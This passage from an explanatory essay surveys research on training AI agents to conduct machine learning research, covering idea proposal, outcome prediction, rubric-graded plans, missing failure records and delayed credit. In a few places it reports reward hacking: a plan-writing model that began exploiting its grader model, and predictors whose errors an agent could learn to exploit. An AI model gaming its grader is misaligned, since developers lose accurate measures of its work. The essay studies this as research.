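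Faraday may also be able to handle larger experiments. It scored higher than Claude on five of eight new tasks that allowed up to eight hours and eight GPUs. Each agent made only one attempt per task, and nobody has compared the judge with human experts at that scale.

### Improving a metric in a fixed time

The agent in the earlier engineering exercises built predictors for given datasets. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a model to propose ideas for training language models. It worked on two problems. The first was to train a model with 124 million parameters to the lowest possible loss in 25 minutes on eight GPUs. The second was to improve GRPO itself, judged by how many mathematics problems a small model could solve after a fixed training time.

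The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, writes an idea in ordinary language. A second model turns the idea into a code change, and a scheduler sends the new program to free GPUs. The experiment's result is the reward, and an idea that fails to run scores 0. GRPO compares all the ideas from that round, 128 for the first problem and 256 for the second. Running 128 ideas at once on eight GPUs each takes 1,024 GPUs, and the 68 rounds of training would take up to 29,000 GPU-hours.

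Training raised average accuracy on the GRPO problem from 25.3% to 34.3% over 40 rounds, but the best idea in each round showed no clear improvement. The final average was still below the original recipe's 48.0%, partly because failed ideas count as zero.

The ideas also became much less varied. In the first round on the other problem, 51 of the 128 ideas were one of two simple changes, either swapping one normalisation method for another or averaging parameters over several points in training. By the last round, 119 were. The model also reasoned for less time before proposing an idea. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated.

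This behaviour is sensible given the reward, which is 1 divided by the loss. The original recipe, with a loss of 3.255, would earn 0.307. Suppose that a safe idea runs 90% of the time and earns 0.308, while an ambitious one runs 10% of the time and earns 0.318. Failed runs earn nothing, so the average rewards are 0.277 and 0.032, and training favours the safe idea. But a researcher who can test 128 ideas and keep the best should prefer ambitious ones, since at least one would almost certainly run.

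Rewarding only the best idea in each group would change this preference, but it would also reward lucky runs. Si and colleagues tried penalising similar ideas, rewarding longer reasoning and showing the model its earlier results. They saw no clear gains in the first rounds and stopped.

Search worked better than training in the same set-up. A frontier model received the results of earlier ideas, then proposed some new ideas and variations on the successful ones. Within ten rounds, this raised accuracy on the GRPO problem from 48.0% to 69.4%. On the other problem, it cut the time needed to reach a target loss from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though the best human recipe takes 2.1. Stronger models did the searching, so the comparison with training isn't equal. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas help larger models or work on other datasets.

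The loss of variety may be partly due to training on one problem at a time. In *Scientist World*, Lu, Konan and Liu (2026) used AI agents to turn 1,000 papers into research problems, each with the score of the paper's own method as the one to beat. They trained a small model to propose ideas, had a fixed frontier model carry them out, and used the experimental results as the reward. The small model's score rose by 158%. On the median held-out problem, its ideas did about as well as those of frontier models.

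This is good evidence that skill at proposing ideas can carry over to new problems. But a median doesn't show whether the rare best ideas improved, which was the weakness in Si and colleagues' experiment. The problems are also small, with a median of 0.4 GPU-hours to build one. No person reviewed them.

### Predicting which method will win

If a model could predict which ideas will work, a developer could run fewer experiments. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained this as a separate skill in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. They collected pairs of methods that a conference paper had compared on at least three benchmarks, and labeled the method that won on more of them as better. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs to predict the better method. A search program supplied the model with summaries of relevant older papers.

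On 1,585 pairs that each included a newer method, fine-tuning raised accuracy from about 51% to 77%. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the same winner when the order of the two methods was reversed. Some of the gain may therefore come from more consistent answers rather than better judgement.

Wen and colleagues also compared the system with experts on 45 pairs from language research. The system was right on 29 pairs (64.4%), and a majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%), but 45 pairs are too few to measure the gap precisely. On a set of 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out, the system's accuracy was 63.6%. This figure is probably a better guide to the system's practical value, because published papers leave out many ideas that failed.

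Testing only the predicted winner of each pair of ideas would halve the number of experiments. A developer would miss the better idea in 23% of pairs at 77% accuracy, and in 36% of pairs at 63.6% accuracy. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small fine-tuned models can match or beat frontier models at a similar task, but it did not measure how much the small models' predictions help developers choose ideas to pursue.

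Two later projects use predictions to guide research. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) builds a predictor into a research agent to decide which candidate experiments get computing time. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 records from nine research settings, of experiments that took about 66 GPU-hours each on average. Giving a language model knowledge from past experiments helped it rank untried changes. In searches with a fixed budget, the best gain increased by 15.8% when this knowledge came from the same setting and by 11.6% when it came from other settings, so much of the benefit carried over to different problems.

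Predictions can also replace most of the experiments during reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, a language model predicts the score of every attempt, and the system also runs about 10% of the groups for real. It uses those groups to fit a curve that converts predicted scores into likely real ones. Each real group then counts

ρ = 1 + η² / η₀²

times as much as a predicted one, where η² is the current mean squared error of the predictions and η₀² is the error at the end of a warm-up phase. If the error doubles, the weight of a real group rises from 2 to 3.

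This made training three to four times faster, and the agents did at least as well as those trained entirely on real results. Agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters also beat open models with 48 and 120 billion on held-out benchmarks. However, the correction curve can't reverse the order of two predictions, so the agent can still learn to exploit the predictor's errors.

### Writing a plan that meets a rubric

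Scoring a research plan takes less compute than scoring an experiment because nothing has to run. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract a research goal and a rubric from each of 6,872 machine learning papers. Each rubric lists ten things that a good plan should include. Experts who checked a sample considered 84% of these items necessary.

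The model in training sees only the goal and writes a plan of up to 750 words. A frozen copy of the original model grades the plan using the rubric and a reference solution. It counts a rubric item as met only if the relevant part of the plan also follows seven general guidelines, such as giving specific details and justifying choices. The reward is the share of items met, minus 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format. The grader is no more capable than the original model, so for the method to work, checking a plan against the rubric must be easier than writing a plan without it.

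Experts compared plans for 100 new goals and preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons. The average rating rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts judged the trained model's plans more thorough and more likely to lead to good results, but preferred them in only 44% of comparisons on clarity and 36% on feasibility. The model also started to exploit the grader during training. After about 120 updates, the grader's scores kept rising but began to diverge from a stronger model's scores, so Goel and colleagues used the version from update 100.

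A model trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine learning goals, as graded by a panel of frontier models. It may have learned general planning skills, such as checking for alternative explanations. It may also have learned to write the kind of detailed plan that graders score highly, and this test can't separate the two effects.

Nobody carried out any of the plans. The experts' preference is weak evidence that the trained model's plans would lead to better research, given how poorly ratings of proposals held up in Si, Hashimoto and Yang's study.

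### Does skill at the parts add up?

The table shows what each system was given and how its developers tested it on new material.

| Trained skill | Supplied to the model | Result on new material | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating a figure (Falck and colleagues) | Question, claim and method | Beat both rivals on 60% of 68 tasks, according to the judge used in training | Original projects |
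| Proposing ideas (Si and colleagues) | Problem, metric and starting code | None: each model was scored on the problem it trained on | Larger models and other datasets |
| Proposing ideas (Lu and colleagues) | Problem, metric and a model to carry out the ideas | Matched frontier models on the median problem | Choosing a problem |
| Predicting a winner (Wen and colleagues) | Both methods and the benchmarks | 77% accuracy on published pairs, 63.6% on unpublished ideas | Whether the predictions speed up research |
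| Writing a plan (Goel and colleagues) | Goal and constraints | Experts preferred the trained model in 70% of comparisons | Carrying out the plans |

All five systems start from a question someone else chose. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave judgements of novelty and value to people. Lu and colleagues excluded papers whose main contribution was a theory, a dataset, a benchmark or a single finding, because they wanted problems with a number to improve. None of the systems learns to choose a question or to decide when to end a whole line of research. Faraday gets some practice at interpreting failed experiments, but the paper already gives the expected result.

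If agents are not trained on one stage of research, that stage limits how much training on the others can help. Suppose a project succeeds only if the question is worthwhile, the design is sound and the experiment works as intended, with independent probabilities of 20%, 50% and 50%. The project succeeds 5% of the time. Raising the last two probabilities to 90% would more than triple the success rate, to 16%, but even perfect design and execution could not raise it above 20%. The same training would add more percentage points to the success rate if people chose better questions.

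The evidence of transfer is stronger in coding. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes a model trained on 1,700 coding tasks and tested on six external benchmarks, four of which came out after the developers had collected the training data. The overall improvement was statistically significant. One benchmark consisted of software projects lasting several hours, longer than any training task. But the model's behaviour changed in ways that the training tasks and reward had favoured, and every test involved coding.

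Research agents have had fewer tests of this kind. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly measured progress within a single problem. It examines whether experience with one machine learning task helps an agent start on another, search for solutions and choose a final one. A positive result would show transfer between subtasks, but not from subtasks to whole projects.

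Inherent expects replication to lead to original research through a series of less and less specified tasks. Its *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) proposes removing more than one figure from each paper, changing the computing budget, and eventually asking the agent to replicate papers that don't exist. Falck and colleagues tried a small version of the last step. Claude created 20 imagined tasks by changing either the dataset or the claim in tasks from ten papers. The judge preferred Faraday to GPT-5.5 on 19 of them. Falck and colleagues caution that they did not compare the judge's scores on such tasks with human experts' scores.

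Claude also chose the claims in that test, so Faraday still didn't have to find a question. A more direct test would compare an agent before and after training on subtasks. Each version would be given a broad research area and choose its own questions and experiments, and experts would judge the finished projects without knowing which version produced them.

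## Why can agents not simply imitate recorded research?

Imitation doesn't require a verifier, so a developer could try training an agent on records of how people did research to teach it to choose questions and abandon bad ones. Papers are by far the most plentiful record, but they contain little of that process.

To imitate a researcher, a model needs a sequence of situations, each paired with the decision that the researcher made in it. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, fine-tune a model on such sequences by minimising

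L(θ) = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | p, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

Here p is the initial prompt, aₜ is the researcher's decision at step t, and π is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to that decision given the earlier ones. A paper contains the final decisions and an argument for them, usually not in the order the researchers made them. A model trained on papers therefore gets much more practice at presenting finished research than at conducting it.

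### What a paper leaves out

In a hypothetical project, a student suspects that a language model learns better if it sees easy texts before hard ones. Her first two runs crash, and the third shows a small gain that disappears when she repeats it with other seeds. A colleague mentions over lunch that the effect of data order often depends on the learning rate, which developers usually lower towards the end of training. She finds that ordering texts by difficulty makes no difference, but the model benefits from seeing its best texts while the learning rate is falling. She drops her original idea, spends two months on the new one and stops at a medium-sized model because larger runs would not finish before a conference deadline.

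| Event | In the paper | Where a trace might survive |
|---|---|---|
| The original idea about difficulty | Nothing | Early versions of the code |
| Two crashed runs | Nothing | Log files, until somebody deletes them |
| A gain that vanished with new seeds | Nothing | An experiment-tracking service |
| The colleague's remark | Perhaps a name in the acknowledgements | Nowhere |
| Reasons for changing direction | Nothing | Messages to a supervisor |
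| Reason for stopping at a medium size | A line about limited computing | Messages to co-authors |

The student needed the most judgement when deciding to distrust her first gain, follow up the remark and drop her idea, but the paper would present the final method as the obvious thing to study.

Papers are incomplete even about the final method. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 machine learning papers with 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements. The study also analysed 24,008 attempts by AI agents at RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. Failed attempts accounted for 90.2% of the cost in dollars and 59.2% of the tokens. A write-up of the best attempt would leave out most of this work, though the shares for human research may be quite different.

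### What successes cannot teach

Suppose 100 projects begin with a disappointing result. The researchers abandon 60 and continue with 40, of which 10 eventually lead to a paper. In the published record, every project with a disappointing start continued and succeeded. A model trained on that record would learn to continue every time, although the researchers continued only 40 of the projects and 30 of those failed. This is survivorship bias, and a larger collection of papers would not correct it, because the abandoned and failed projects would still be missing.

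The bias also leaves an agent poorly prepared for its own mistakes. An agent that makes a poor decision 5% of the time has a 54% chance of making at least one such decision in a project with 15 decisions. It then has to notice the mistake and recover, but polished accounts of successful projects contain few examples of either.

Developers often filter their training data further. Goel and colleagues took all their machine learning goals from accepted papers. The system in *SKT* (2026), which trains agents to use written instructions, keeps an attempt only if it earns full marks. After a failure, the agent restarts the task without seeing what went wrong, and a task it never completes successfully within its budget adds no example. This is a sensible way to teach correct execution, but it removes every example of a failed approach. *Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) argues that training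 data should also include badly posed questions, failed replications and abandoned branches.

Two experiments tested whether records of failure help an agent, though in both the agent read the records rather than being trained on them. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted a set of scientific coding tasks (Wang, 2026, *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*). It passed 31.6%, and the same share on a fresh attempt without any record. With a short note on what had failed and what to try instead, it passed 36.8%. The percentages fit a set of 38 tasks, which would make the gain only two tasks. In the second experiment, agents with records of successes solved one of three problems in mathematical physics, while agents with records of failures solved all three.

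Liu and colleagues found a more mixed effect on five RE-Bench tasks. One agent read a paper-style description of the reference solution, and another read structured notes that included earlier agents' dead ends. The agent with the notes made useful progress sooner on all five tasks and finished with a better score on three. On one of the other two, it kept to a design recommended in the notes, while the other agent compressed the input in a way that was not in the notes. With an older model, the notes helped on both of those tasks. Knowing about past failures can therefore save a capable agent time but also narrow its search.

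### Why coding and mathematics suffer less

Public software projects keep a commit history, which stores each change to the code with its date and usually a short message. Many also keep reviewers' discussions of their objections to changes, and tests that check whether each version works. A model can often be trained on the faulty version, the objection and the repair. Developers can also generate new failures easily by running agents on tasks with tests. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examines 1,794 attempts by coding agents, of which 1,184 failed.

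Mathematicians publish proofs but few records of the approaches that failed. The Polymath projects, in which mathematicians work on a problem together in public blog comments, are an exception. The missing records matter less than in machine learning research because a model can make its own failed attempts at a proof and a checker can score them immediately.

### Which public records exist

Experiment-tracking services, such as Weights & Biases, store the settings and loss curves of each run, including failed runs. They rarely store why someone started or stopped a run, and most of the data is private. Speedrun leaderboards publish the code and log behind each new record, which shows how different people improved one recipe step by step, but they leave out attempts that did not set a record.

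Training logbooks come closer to recording decisions alongside the situations that prompted them. When Meta released its language model OPT-175B in 2022, it also published the engineers' logbook, which describes hardware failures, unstable training and what the team did about them. But such a logbook mostly covers how to keep one large run going, not whether the run was worth starting. Some scientists keep public laboratory notebooks, which cover more of a project, but the practice is rare in machine learning.

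Peer-review threads are useful because they include some unsuccessful work. The ICLR conference publishes reviews and authors' replies for rejected papers as well as accepted ones. But these threads start only after researchers have finished a project and thought it worth submitting, so they contain few of the decisions made during the project. *Discovery Foundation Models* warns that notebooks, code histories and reviews often omit the alternatives to a decision or justify it after the fact.

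### Extracting decisions from code

Gong and colleagues built the dataset ResearchTrails from commit histories. A language model reads the code changes in order, groups those that belong to the same research decision, and quotes the code that supports each one. They started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS 2022–2025 and found matching code for about 5,000. Most of those projects had too little visible history from before publication. The final dataset contains 13,271 decisions from 599 projects, or 4% of the original papers.

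The researchers later replaced 12.1% of these decisions and abandoned another 11.5% without a clear replacement. The dataset therefore contains ideas people dropped during successful projects, but no projects they dropped altogether. It also leaves out most experimental results, because the extraction keeps the code but discards log contents and notebook outputs. In the invented project, a model would see the student change her method without seeing the result that persuaded her.

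Even so, the histories contain information that papers lack. Gong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the first one, two or three decisions from 134 other projects and asked it to predict the next one. A judge model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 by its similarity to the real decision.

| Guidance given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Lessons drawn from final papers | 1.33 |
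| Lessons drawn from histories in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| Lessons drawn from histories in the real order | 1.62 |

The lessons came from only 19 projects, so a larger sample might change the size of the gain. The comparison with shuffled histories suggests that the order of decisions matters, and that order is the information most likely to be missing from a paper.

They also trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on the histories. During fine-tuning, the model kept assigning higher probability to the real decisions, but its own proposals stopped improving after three passes through the data. Reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward then raised the average score from 1.20 to 1.51. This reward measures how closely a proposal resembles what a person did next, so a better idea can score 0 and a faithful copy of a person's mistake can score 4. The test did not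 measure whether following the model's proposals would lead to better research.

AI companies' private records could fill many of the gaps. A company may have the code, results and internal messages from the same project, even one it never published. Its chats may preserve some of the advice senior researchers give to junior ones. If 500 researchers each left a record of five research decisions a week, the company would collect about 125,000 in a year, more than nine times as many as ResearchTrails contains. But people make some decisions in conversation or for reasons they never write down, and somebody would still have to connect each message to the right experiment. The public datasets come from papers, public code and agents' own runs, so they provide little evidence about how well training on private records would work.

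### Reconstructing the missing reasoning

A language model can read a paper and write a plausible account of how the researchers reached their results. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, identify three obstacles to getting the real account. Papers rarely give the order of events, only the researchers know their reasons, and people remember their own past reasoning imperfectly. Code versions and logs can help establish the order, but they cannot confirm the reasons.

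Li and Chen traced eight projects using the researchers' own accounts. In each, the decisive change affected one part of the project and followed from a particular result or paper. One team was building a system that could learn to describe tables in words from only a few hundred examples. The team realised that copying facts from a table was easy to learn from so few examples but writing fluent text was not, so it replaced the part that wrote text with a pre-trained model and kept the part that copied facts. A record of only the score and the new design would not show why the team kept part of the old one.

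Much larger datasets rely on models to reconstruct the research process. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) describes 1,170 artificial records of how a researcher might have arrived at an idea or proposal, with a median of 134 messages each. Guo calls the main difficulty the "hindsight problem". Many lines of reasoning can lead to the same proposal, and a model that has already seen the proposal tends to go straight to it. To reduce this bias, one model writes the steps without seeing the final proposal, while a second model that has seen it checks for leaks and steers the first towards it.

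Guo acknowledges that the records may still be too tidy and include too few failed attempts, and he reports no evidence that training on them improves an agent. *From Final Artifacts to Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs how experts might have written long documents, and likewise treats these reconstructions as a substitute for the experts' unrecorded trial and error. *Structure Liberates* (2026) generates some research records without revealing the outcome to the model. This removes the hindsight, but the decisions are then the model's rather than the researchers'.

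### Letting agents keep the records

Agents can record their work as they go, so no one has to reconstruct it later. The Scientist World dataset from Lu and colleagues contains about 6,400 hours of agents' research. An average attempt lasts 5.4 hours and includes 25 experiments and 3.7 revisions of the idea. The dataset also records the measured improvement over the source paper's result. *Camyla* (2026), a project on medical image analysis, recorded 232,499 events from 40 successful and 22 unsuccessful experiments. *XScientist* (2026) proposes a format that keeps failed and discarded branches, partly so that later agents can tell whether someone changed the metric midway or dropped a failed baseline.

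There is some evidence that training on such records helps. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) fine-tuned models on attempts by Qwen3-32B at automatically generated machine learning tasks. Average performance on MLGym, a separate benchmark, rose by 3.0% for a model with 8 billion parameters and 3.2% for one with 14 billion. Few training tasks closely resembled the test tasks, so the models probably learned something general. But the gains were small, and every test task came with a score.

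Agents' logs can also preserve mistaken reasoning that a paper would omit. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, gave an agent 11,000 GPU-hours to find a better mix of training data for a model that reads images and text. A new session started whenever a job finished, so the agent relied on a logbook of its earlier results and reasons. The agent thought that long explanations were lowering the model's scores on science questions, and it tried two changes to the training data. It then discovered that the grader rejected correct answers followed by a line break. A model trained on the logbook could learn when to suspect a measurement error, which it could not learn from the corrected scores alone.

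However, agents' records contain the agents' own judgement, so a developer who wants to train on the best decisions has to identify them, which requires a verifier. Keeping only the attempts with the highest scores brings back survivorship bias, as well as the noise and reward hacking that affect those scores.

Researchers' sessions with coding agents could capture human judgement instead. Liu and colleagues point out that these conversations already record instructions, results and abandoned directions. Their proposed tool sorts each session into events such as decisions, experiments and dead ends, and notes whether the person or the agent suggested each one. It would record many of the reasons for decisions before anyone knew the outcome. But their experiments used records compiled from papers, code and agents' logs, so they do not show whether training on such sessions would improve an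 agent. As agents take over more of the work, the sessions may contain fewer human decisions.

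## Can training reward ideas whose value is recognised years later?

Even a complete record of a research project shows which decisions the researchers made, but not which ones were good. Sometimes nobody can tell for years, because an idea needs faster computers, more data or another idea before it works. A developer can't wait that long to update a model, so training would need an earlier signal that predicts whether an idea will turn out to be valuable.

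### Ideas that had to wait

Neural networks are the best-known case of an idea whose value was recognised years later. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) recounts that researchers invented backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter, in 1963 and had reinvented it twice by 1988. Fukushima and Miyake described a convolutional network, a design suited to images, in 1982, and LeCun and colleagues trained one with backpropagation in 1989. But most of the field adopted deep networks only after 2012, when Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton used one to win an image recognition contest by a wide margin. They trained it on two GPUs with 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection first released in 2009.

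Hooker attributes much of the delay to hardware. Neural networks mostly multiply large matrices, and the general-purpose processors of the 1980s and 1990s were slow at this because all the data had to pass through one narrow channel between processor and memory. GPUs, originally developed for graphics and video games, do many simple calculations at once. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to learn to classify cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives.

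Diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step, needed other ideas to work well. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues published the method in 2015, but few people took it up at first. In 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel combined it with a better network and a simpler loss, which trained the network to predict the noise in an image. The results were competitive with the best rival methods, and within two years several popular image generators used diffusion models.

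Early enthusiasm can also be misleading. In 2017, Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced capsule networks, which were meant to represent how the parts of an object fit together. They attracted a lot of interest but never replaced convolutional networks. Hooker cites a 2019 paper by Barham and Isard on the difficulty of training capsule networks, whose operations ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and similar chips. The idea may be inferior, or it may just need more suitable hardware. An agent rewarded for early citations in 2018 would have learned to propose capsule networks. Early experimental results can mislead too, since an agent rewarded for them in 1990 would have learned to avoid deep networks.

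### How common late recognition is

These cases are easy to find in hindsight, so they don't show how often recognition comes late. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured the delay for 22 million papers. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, T, and added up how far the paper fell below that line:

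B = Σₜ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for t = 0 to T

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper whose citations rise steadily has a B of 0. If a paper receives one citation a year from year 0 to year 9 and 101 in year 10, its B is 450. If it receives one a year from year 0 to year 2 and 31 in year 3, its B is 30.

Ke and colleagues conclude that late recognition is not exceptional, because B varied continuously from ordinary papers to extreme cases. Long delays are still uncommon by this measure, since a B of about 33 puts a paper in the top 1%. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) also describes late recognition as fairly rare, with well-cited papers usually gaining most of their credit within three to five years. But most papers never receive enough citations to have a high B, so delays may be more common among important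 papers.

For about 80% of the papers whose recognition was most delayed, at least three-quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. A model trained only on one field's reactions would have little chance of predicting that recognition. The study's data come from journals, while machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so it gives no reliable estimate of how often recognition is delayed in machine learning.

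Late citation doesn't always mean late use. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with fewer variables, has a B of 3,978, and its citations rose sharply in 2002. Statisticians had used the method for decades by then, often citing a 1933 paper by Hotelling instead.

### How little a late reward teaches

Suppose that a project involves K independent decisions, each of which adds either +1 or −1 to its eventual value with equal probability. The only reward is the total:

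R = x₁ + x₂ + … + x_K

The contribution of any one decision has a standard deviation of 1, and the other K − 1 decisions together have a standard deviation of √(K − 1). The signal-to-noise ratio for that decision is therefore

1 / √(K − 1) ≈ 1 / √K

Averaging over N projects multiplies this ratio by √N. To keep the ratio at a chosen level z, a developer needs

N = z²(K − 1)

To have an 80% chance of detecting whether a decision helps (z = 2.8), the developer needs about 70 projects for 10 decisions, 780 for 100 and 7,800 for 1,000. Each project provides information about all the decisions at once, so the number of projects needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions, K, rather than to K².

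Luck increases the number of projects needed. If outside events, such as the arrival of a better GPU, add variance e² to the outcome, N becomes z²(K − 1 + e²). With K = 100 decisions and e² = 100, N doubles to about 1,560 projects.

If recognition took five years, ten updates would take 50 years, even with all of these projects running in parallel. A company would have replaced the model long before the first update.

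Analyses of the training algorithms show the same growth in noise. According to *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the variance of a standard update in policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, grows almost linearly with the number of steps. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) derives a similar result for language model agents. Both papers propose randomly changing the model's parameters and keeping the changes that do well, which avoids this source of noise but doesn't make the outcome arrive any sooner.

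Other methods try to divide the credit more accurately. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the known outcome to revise the estimated value of each step. The method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes credit for the whole attempt with credit for single steps, and it beat the alternatives on simulated household and shopping tasks. But according to a survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), researchers have tested such methods on attempts of 5 to 30 turns, while research agents may run experiments for days.

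### Discounting and prediction

The usual way to reduce noise from distant outcomes is discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is slightly less than 1. *Variance Reduction for Evolution Strategies via Structured Control Variates* (2019) notes that discounting biases updates towards early rewards, but that the updates are too noisy to use without it.

The bias toward quick rewards is extreme for research. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps a day and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A reward after one day keeps 37% of its value, and a reward after two weeks keeps less than a millionth. An idea rewarded after two weeks would need a reward almost half a million times as large to count as much as an idea rewarded after one day. GRPO would scale the late rewards back up if every reward were equally late, but not if quick rewards were also available.

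The developer could choose a γ that preserves half the value after five years, about 0.9999962. But the reward for today's decision would then also depend on nearly everything the agent did over those five years, so the noise would return.

A more promising approach is to train a value function, a model that predicts the eventual value V of a project from its current state. Each decision then earns the change in the prediction:

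credit = V(after the decision) − V(before the decision)

The credits over a whole project sum to the final outcome minus the initial prediction. If the predictions were perfect, each decision would get immediate feedback, without noise from the other decisions.

The predictions don't have to be very accurate, as long as their errors are random. If each prediction has an independent error with standard deviation e, the credit has noise variance 2e², compared with K − 1 when the agent waits for the outcome. For a project with 100 decisions, the value function is less noisy whenever e is below about seven times the typical effect of a single decision. Systematic errors are a bigger problem, as with any learned reward. The value function also has to learn from past outcomes, and for recent research only early outcomes are available.

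### Patel's argument about conceptual breakthroughs

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues in an essay that developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train AI to make major conceptual breakthroughs. He was responding to the view that AI will be unusually good at science because science, like coding, is verifiable. He wrote the essay after interviewing the physicist Michael Nielsen in April 2026.

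His main objection is that verification can take centuries. Ancient Athenians rejected the idea that the Earth orbits the Sun because the stars would then appear to shift during the year, and nobody measured this shift until 1838. A better theory can also do worse on the evidence available at the time. When Copernicus published his Sun-centred model in 1543, it was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred one and no simpler, so a reward for accuracy would have favoured Ptolemy's.

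Patel adds that the same research strategy can succeed in one case and fail in another. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and they found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also differed from predictions, they proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, which didn't exist. Einstein's general relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915. Patel concludes that nobody can reliably tell in advance which research programme will be productive, and that a community of AI scientists would need members who pursue different ideas stubbornly for decades.

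This is a strong argument against waiting for the final verdict on an idea, but a weaker one against using earlier signals. Patel points out that physicists accepted special relativity before experiments clearly favoured it over Lorentz's rival interpretation, so they must have had some useful way to judge it. In the interview, *Michael Nielsen* on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggests that developers could give AI systems the same preferences as those physicists, such as a taste for simple theories. Nielsen replies that science gets stuck where its existing methods and preferences no longer work. If he is right, a value function trained on past discoveries would be least reliable for the ideas that matter most.

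Another difficulty, raised in a reader's comment on the essay, is that reinforcement learning needs a fixed objective, but researchers often disagree about what should count as success.

### Is machine learning different?

Machine learning researchers can usually find out whether an idea works sooner than astronomers can, because they can build the system they have proposed and test it. When Vaswani and colleagues introduced the Transformer in 2017, they reported record translation scores after 3.5 days of training on eight GPUs. Within a year and a half, other teams had used it to build two influential language models, the first GPT and BERT. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected the mistaken scaling advice of 2020 only two years later.

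Machine learning does have cases like Copernicus's. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that one large model could attempt many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. On many benchmarks, it scored well below smaller models fine-tuned for the task, so a reward based on those benchmarks would have favoured the older approach. Here too, researchers recognised the new approach's value within a few years.

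The longer delays in machine learning had a different cause from those in Patel's examples. Researchers could test deep networks in 1990, but the tests usually gave poor results with the hardware and data of the time. This is an extreme case of the scale-transfer problem. A developer can reduce that problem by rewarding ideas whose advantage grows with compute, but no experiment can test an idea on chips or data that don't exist yet.

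Current hardware may be keeping researchers from recognising other good ideas. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, which encourages manufacturers to design for models that are already popular. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimised for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. A reward that counts running time, like Tian and Yang's, would strengthen this bias.

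Patel's argument therefore applies to only part of machine learning research. Most of an AI company's research tasks, such as debugging code, running comparisons and tuning training recipes, don't require a conceptual breakthrough. How much the problem Patel describes limits automated research depends on whether incremental work is enough to keep AI improving.

### Training on citations

Citations offer a large record of which ideas researchers later found useful. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used them in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* to train what amounts to a value function for research ideas. They formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers published up to 2024. The papers in each pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations than the other. They then used GRPO to train a model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more-cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

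The 30-billion-parameter version's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On papers from 2025, published after the training period, it rose from 71.7% to 83.1%. Accuracy also improved on comparisons between papers with the same author or on similar topics, so the model was not relying only on famous names and fashionable subjects.

Tong and colleagues then used a 4-billion-parameter version of the judge as a reward. A second model, Scientific Thinker, reads a highly cited paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter Thinker's ideas to the original model's 81.5% of the time. But when the reward came from a judge with no citation training, the trained model still won 73.0% of the time.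 Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to write the kind of proposal that language models tend to choose.

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the ideas and that the judge may miss papers that become influential late. They define a paper's impact as all the citations it will ever receive, but they have to train on the citations it has received so far. The 2025 papers have had little more than a year to collect citations, so the good result on them shows that the judge can predict early popularity. It would probably have given a high score to capsule networks, which attracted a lot of early attention but never became widely used.

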